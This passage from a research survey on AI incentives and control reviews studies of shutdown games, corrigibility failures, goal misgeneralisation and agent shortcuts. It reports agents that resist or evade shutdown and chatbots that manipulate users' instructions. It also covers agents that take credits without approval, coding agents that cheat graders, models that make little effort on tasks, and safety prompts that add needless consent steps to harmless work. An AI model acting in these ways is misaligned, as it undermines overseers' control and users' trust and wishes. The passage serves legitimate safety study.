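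Both designs can also lead the agent to ignore a real correction. A direct learner ignores it if it judges the feedback uninformative, perhaps wrongly. A counterfactual agent ignores it if the user would not have made the correction under the safe policy. For example, a user might see the diamonds pile up and say that two are enough. Under the safe policy, no diamonds would have moved and the user would not have said this, so the agent keeps collecting.

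### The prior as a new proxy

A direct learner needs a *prior*, which is its initial belief about θ*, and a *likelihood*, which is a model of how people behave for each possible θ*. The learner never observes θ*, so it cannot learn the likelihood from experience, and the designers have to supply it. The main objection to this approach is that the prior and likelihood become the new proxy, and if they are wrong, more feedback may not help.

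*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer makes a sign error. A safe plan is worth 1, and a risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Because of this error, one agent in ten has a reward function that values the risky plan at 2 + 52θ.

| Plan | True value | Faulty agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, if θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
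| Risky, if θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 |

The faulty agent is unsure about θ and updates its beliefs correctly. But it prefers the risky plan for either value of θ, so nothing the human does can change which plan it prefers. There is a 5% chance that the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and this case contributes −2.5 to the average result. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

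Adding a shutdown option worth 0 after the risky plan begins does not help, because the faulty agent expects at least 2 from continuing. If designers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe plan and then shut down any agent that starts the risky one. This earns 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the agent finds a way to reach the risky outcome without passing the point where the human can shut it down, the average becomes negative again.

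Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a sound agent shuts itself down. *Utility indifference* sets the reward for shutdown equal to the reward the agent expects from continuing. In Carey's simple version, the agent still avoids the button if doing so brings even a trivial benefit, such as parts it can reuse.

Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a check for such errors. The agent follows human orders for a trial period and tests whether its model predicts them. If the model fails, the agent obeys orders from then on. Carey replies that an agent may record two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. It then predicts every order during the trial, but always performs the bad action afterwards.

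*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) makes a version of this objection about agents that modify themselves. It argues that such an agent, when optimising a narrow measure, may discard the concepts it needs to represent consent or harm. Corrections that involve those concepts would then look like noise to the agent. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

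Better models of people can reduce the problem. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games that does not require the human to be rational. In the larger games it could solve, the human taught and the robot interpreted the lessons correctly. But designers still have to choose a model of human behaviour.

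An uncertain agent has an advantage over one with a fixed proxy, because people can correct any mistake that is possible under its prior. But an off switch is most needed for mistakes that nobody foresaw. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The agent should have no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks an agent in a CIRL game could meet these conditions, but he does not show how to build one.

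### What keeps a human in control

A response incentive on the shutdown instruction is not enough to give a human control, because the agent might respond by doing the opposite. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse what else is needed. Their diagrams, which Carey later called *shutdown games*, contain the path

agent's first decision → human's instruction → agent's second decision → shutdown → human's utility.

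They use the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could discourage the user from ending the conversation, or open a new window when told to stop. Carey and Everitt prove that three conditions together guarantee the human an average utility of at least zero:

- **Obedience.** The agent always shuts down if told to, even in situations where the human would not normally give the order.
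- **Vigilance.** The human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- **Caution.** Shutting down would leave the human with an average utility of at least zero.

The proof compares continuing with stopping. Whenever continuing would be worse, a vigilant human orders the agent to stop, and the agent obeys. In every other case, the human does at least as well as under shutdown. The average value for the human is therefore at least the value of shutting down, which is zero or higher because the agent is cautious.

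Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable. If it arranged for shutdown to cause the human a loss of 20, a vigilant human would let it continue even if that caused a loss of 10.

An agent can also shut down at the right times without being under control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction, then does the opposite, which is what the user originally wanted. If the user's wishes changed and they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would still do the opposite of what they said, and their utility would be −1, compared with 0 for shutdown. Carey and Everitt call an agent *non-obstructive* if the human would do at least as well as under shutdown even after such a change of mind. They prove that, for changes that leave the human vigilant, non-obstruction requires both obedience and vigilance.

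CIRL does not guarantee either condition. In another of their examples, an operator wants option 0, 1 or 2, and the agent can distort the operator's report so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. The agent expects to do slightly better by distorting the report and then reversing the distortion than by leaving the operator alone. If it is wrong about the operator, who in fact reports accurately, it always chooses the wrong option and the average utility is −2/3. An agent that left the operator alone and followed the report would get +2/3 in either case.

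Carey and Everitt propose letting the agent maximise any reward, subject to the three conditions. But the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, and designers who could calculate that would have little need for an off switch. In practice, designers would have to approximate the conditions. They could have AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human to improve vigilance, and penalise large or irreversible effects to encourage caution.

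Obedience does not depend on the human's values, but the agent still has to know what counts as shutting down. Cutting the agent's power may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has already passed its work to other agents.

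## What an incentive diagram cannot show

Even a flawless analysis of an incentive diagram can be wrong about the agent. The arrows don't show how strong each effect is, and the modeller may have left out a cause. The trained system may also pursue something other than the utility in the diagram's diamond node, or pursue that utility badly.

### Same arrows, different results

Suppose a tutor decides how many hours a week, h, pupils spend on practice tests, up to a limit of four. Practice affects what the pupils learn and how familiar they are with the format of the test, and the score is the sum of the two:

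- practice → learning → score
- practice → familiarity → score

Two invented models share these arrows. In model A, learning is 2h and familiarity is h. In model B, practice tests crowd out teaching, so learning is 2h − h²/2 and familiarity is h + h²/2. The score is 3h in both models.

| Hours of practice | Score (both models) | Learning in model A | Learning in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
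| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

A tutor who maximises the score picks four hours in both models. In model A this is also best for the pupils, but in model B they learn nothing. The path test gives the same answer for both models, and the district's records of hours and scores would look the same too.

The district can still use the diagram to decide what to measure and at how many hours a week. The models' predictions differ by only half a point of learning at one hour a week but by 8 points at four hours, so a small trial at the upper limit would distinguish between them.

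The district can also act without knowing the functions. If it changes the test format every year, familiarity no longer affects the score, so the score equals learning. The tutor then chooses four hours in model A and two in model B, which is best for the pupils in each case. An analyst can tell without numbers that removing an unintended path will prevent the harm it does, but needs numbers to predict how much harm that would be.

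### Which failures appear in the arrows

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a 2025 blog post by Mateusz from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, sorts Goodhart failures by which part of a causal model somebody got wrong: the *structure* (which variables exist and which affect which), the *functions* (how each variable depends on its parents) or the *randomness* (how the random inputs vary). An outcome counts as a failure only if it falls short of expectations and the person would, with hindsight, have acted differently. A district that hoped for 4 points of learning and got 2, but still picked the best available program, has not failed by this definition.

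The typology places the four variants as follows:

| Variant | Where Mateusz places it |
|---|---|
| Causal | Structure, for example when the action does not lead to the goal at all |
| Extremal | Functions |
| Regressional | Structure: an arrow from the action to the measure that bypasses the goal |
| Adversarial | A change in the environment after the modeller has studied it |

Models A and B differ only in their functions, so a reader cannot detect an extremal failure from the arrows. An adversarial failure can appear anywhere in the model, since an opponent might add an arrow, change a function or choose values that looked like noise.

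The regressional case is debatable. Mateusz reasons that a purely random input cannot respond to anything, so if selecting for a high score also selects for error, an arrow must lead from the action to the error. But a district that picks the top scorer among finished trials tends to pick a lucky class without having made any class luckier. Selecting on the score links learning to luck statistically without any arrow between them, just as hearing the alarm links burglars to earthquakes. The size of the shortfall then depends on how much luck varies compared with learning, which the arrows do not show.

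Misjudging the randomness is often harmless. If noise is simply added to the goal, a wrong guess about it makes the forecast less accurate but doesn't change the best action. A wrong guess does more damage when the best action depends on the noise. For example, planners who greatly underestimate how often very severe accidents happen will prepare too little for them.

### A cause that nobody drew

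The path test covers only the variables in the diagram. Before the district paid its tutors by the point, no answers leaked, and a careful analyst might have drawn a single path, method → learning → score. That diagram fits all the records from the time and has no unintended path, but it lacks a node for leaked answers, which is how the cobra effect arises once tutors are paid by the point.

Mateusz explains why the relationship then seems to break. Setting a variable cannot change a correct causal diagram. But if an arrow's effect depends on something outside the diagram, an action may change that outside variable and make the arrow appear to have changed. In the tutor's case, paying by the point raised the number of leaked answers from 0 to 4. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, makes a similar point about machine learning. It concludes that if a system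 learns without accounting for the causal structure behind its data, which may include hidden variables, its proxy can diverge from the goal.

A cause missing from the diagram leaves evidence. The one-path diagram implies that high-scoring classes have learned a lot, but the class with leaked answers scored 4 and learned nothing. If the district gave a few top-scoring classes new questions, it would find a gap between the old and new scores that its diagram cannot explain. The gap would not identify the missing cause, and it would appear only after a tutor had begun to exploit that cause. That may be too late if the first exploit does lasting harm.

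### Diagrams drawn by language models

A language model might suggest causes that a designer has overlooked. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had agents draw a causal influence diagram of their own task before acting. The method works in three steps:

1. The model reads the task and the list of available actions, then adds nodes and arrows using functions built on the PyCID library. A checker rejects faults such as loops and disconnected parts.
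2. The software turns the diagram into text and adds it to the start of the agent's prompt. The agent works out which node it has reached and what its next action might cause.
3. After each action, the agent can revise the diagram to include what it has just observed.

In one example, an agent must decide whether to run a script. The diagram has one utility node for helpfulness and another for safety, and running harmful code lowers the safety utility.

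Hahm and colleagues tested the method on RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 cases in which a coding agent is asked to run or write risky code. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent refused.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt | With a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% |

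With GPT-4o, the harmful code achieved its purpose in 42% of cases under the method, compared with 54% under the safety prompt and 70% under the ordinary one. On a separate set of phone tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 86% of the dangerous requests. However, success on harmless phone tasks fell by up to 14% for two of the models, mainly because the agents asked for consent before reading text messages. The method's improvement over existing safety prompts was smaller on AgentHarm, whose requests are openly harmful.

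These results show that drawing a diagram can make an agent more careful, but they don't show that the diagrams were correct. The checker checks a diagram's form, so it would accept the tutor's diagram even if it left out the leaked answers. The benchmarks count refusals and successful attacks, but an agent may refuse more often just because the prompt makes it think longer about harm. The example's utility nodes also represent what the agent ought to care about, which may differ from what its training rewarded.

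### Reward in training and the goal that results

Even the reward from training may be the wrong thing to put in the diamond. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent earns its reward throughout training but learns to pursue something else that coincided with it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives a well-known example, in which an agent was trained on a video game with a coin always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward during training, so a diagram with either goal in its diamond would have fitted the agent's behaviour up to that point. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded exactly that, so the problem was not a faulty proxy.

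The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a more general argument the same year in an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward is a signal that a training algorithm uses to change an agent. When an action earns reward, the algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to that action. If the agent went for the coin because it had come to value coins, training would strengthen that value, and the agent would never need a concept of reward. Turner accepts that an agent could come to want reward itself, but thinks designers should not assume it will.

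On this view, an agent may leave its reward function alone even though the diagram allows an incentive to tamper with it. The agent may also pursue a goal that appears nowhere in the diagram. The evidence from coding agents is mixed. The model that Anthropic trained on exploitable environments misbehaved mainly where there was an obvious grader, which looks rather like reward-seeking. Other models seemed to have learned only a set of tricks for cheating.

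Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, separate the trained system from its training objective in a different way. They give the name *objective satisfaction assumption* to the common belief that training produces a system that does as well as possible on its objective. They argue that the belief is almost certainly false for any real system, for three reasons:

- **Approximation error.** A network of limited size may be unable to represent the best solution.
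- **Estimation error.** The training data are a finite and imperfect sample of the situations the system will meet.
- **Optimisation error.** Training stops before it finds the network that fits the data best.

Suppose the objective is a loss, so lower numbers are better. On real-world cases, an ideal system has a loss of 1.0, the best network of the available size 1.2, the network that best fits the training data 1.5, and the trained network 1.6. The three errors are the gaps between these losses: 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Maier and colleagues consider the second, estimation error, the most important because it changes the objective. In the coin game, the coin was always next to the right-hand wall during training, so the training levels did not determine which of the two mattered.

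Some distance between the system and its objective is hard to dispute. However, Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as zero or more, but the optimisation error can be negative because stopping training early sometimes improves performance on new cases.

Maier and colleagues also argue that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI, since nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. This argument is less secure, because a system can fall short of its objective without having a different one, just as a chess player who misses the best move is still trying to win. They also consider the worst kind of Goodhart failure a plausible default, partly because the error could grow in any of the many directions that the proxy doesn't constrain. Nobody has measured the tail of that error, and although this uncertainty is a good reason for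 caution, it is only weak evidence that the tail is heavy.

### Testing what a system responds to

An experimenter can move the coin to find out whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the wall. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

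*Mechanised diagrams* give each variable a second node, its *mechanism*, which represents the rule that determines the variable. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An arrow from another mechanism to the policy means that the agent would behave differently if that part of the world worked differently.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it moves in the chosen direction only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

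0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. Choosing left now gives the 0.70 chance, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch. It will also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice makes it slip 75% of the time. Its policy therefore responds to both mechanisms.

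A further experiment shows whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. The experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The method marks the cheese as the utility and the direction of travel as the decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a systematic set of such experiments recovers the whole diagram, including which agents exist and what each one optimises. The proof assumes that experimenters can change any mechanism and that agents always respond optimally. It also assumes that the diagram includes the relevant variables, so the method does not solve the problem of the missing cause.

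If somebody converts a heater into a cooler, its thermostat will not adapt, but the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known it would control a cooler. Similarly, reinforcement learning would produce a different policy in a different environment, while a finished policy usually carries on as before. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the training process is therefore an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not. A diamond that contains the training reward describes what training pushes the system towards. An experimenter would have to test the finished system to learn what it pursues. This may be practical with a language model, which can read that the consequences of its actions have changed and adjust without more training.

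Mechanised diagrams also reveal a gap in the earlier analysis of recommenders. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks, but this may not protect users' opinions if designers fit the predictions to past users' behaviour. A change in how people react to posts then changes the predictions, which in turn change the policy. The ordinary diagram cannot show this influence because it passes between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no arrows lead into any mechanism except a decision's.

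They also respond to an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Some learning systems combine a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, with an actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent shows no incentive to influence the reward, because the critic's only goal is to predict correctly. Yet the system as a whole clearly does try to influence it. The experiments would identify two agents, and a simpler diagram that merges them shows the missing incentive. The error came from the first diagram rather than from the path test, but an analyst who relied on that diagram would have had no warning.

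### How hard a system tries

A system can have the right goal and still make little effort to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for a given goal:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

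In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model measures some blocks with a noisy instrument and stacks two of them to make the tallest possible tower. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 18 cm if it measured as well as it can. If it actually reaches 17 cm, its goal-directedness is two thirds. To estimate what each model could do, they tested it on parts of the task separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block.

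All eight models tested in March and April 2025 took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the measure captures a real trait.

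A test of how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt does not show what to put in the diagram's diamond, which represents what the agent optimises. A model with a low score may be pursuing another goal well. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether an irrelevant object could attract an agent. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate small grids. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

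The model may have learned to treat keys as worth having, much as the other agent learned to run to the right. But the prompt may have suggested that keys mattered by explaining what they were for. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone often cannot separate a lack of ability from a lack of interest. They therefore also decoded the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the grid. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that looked wrong on the real grid may have made sense on the map.

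### Useful shortcuts that agents leave alone

An incentive is a property of optimal policies, and real systems are not optimal. They can do things that bring them no benefit, like picking up the useless key, or ignore things that would help. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how closely agents' behaviour follows their incentives, focusing on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some aims, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal.

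The experiment used seven tasks that resemble ordinary office and engineering work on a computer. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent can scale the service down, request more money through the official route, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, and ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

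The agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table covers six of the eight versions, with 210 runs each. Its last four counts are calculated from the percentage-point differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with the official route blocked | 37 |
| The same as the first, with vague rules | 14 |
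| The same as the first, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The cleanest test compares the two versions that permit the shortcut. In one of them, the shortcut does not help with the task, so the causal influence diagram has no arrow from the shortcut to success, and the incentive to use it disappears. Use of the shortcut fell from 17 runs to 1 in that version, roughly as the path test would predict.

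The test is less informative when the path is present. An agent with permission to use a helpful shortcut did so only 8% of the time. This may still have been optimal, because models completed 98.9% of the tasks when the official route was open, which left little for the shortcut to improve.

When the official route was blocked, an agent that cared only about finishing would have taken the shortcut whenever it could, but the agents took it in only 18% of runs. Some may have been unable to get around the block, since some tasks required more skill than others. Others seem to have cared about the rules. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and left the work unfinished, while GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. The GPT-5.5 run looks like an example of the third limit, where the diamond leaves out something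 the agent pursues, rather than a failure to optimise.

All ten models faced the same incentives to finish the work, but they behaved very differently. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. An analyst with only the diagrams could not have predicted this. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models on blocked tasks, a reminder of the rules cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, even though it did not remove the path to success.

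The tasks were short simulations, so these rates are not estimates of how often deployed agents break rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 transcripts in which a model clearly suspected it was being tested, and models may have suspected this in other transcripts without mentioning it. They also found no evidence of coherent planning against the user. In 83 of the 86 cases, the shortcut served the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first.

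A defender of incentive analysis could accept all this and still argue that optimal policies indicate where training leads. If a developer trained these models on the blocked tasks and rewarded only completion, training would reinforce the runs in which an agent finished by taking the shortcut, and would not reward GPT-5.5 for its honest report. The models' restraint might then fade, as it did in the coding agents that cheated less after a severe warning and then went back to cheating as before.
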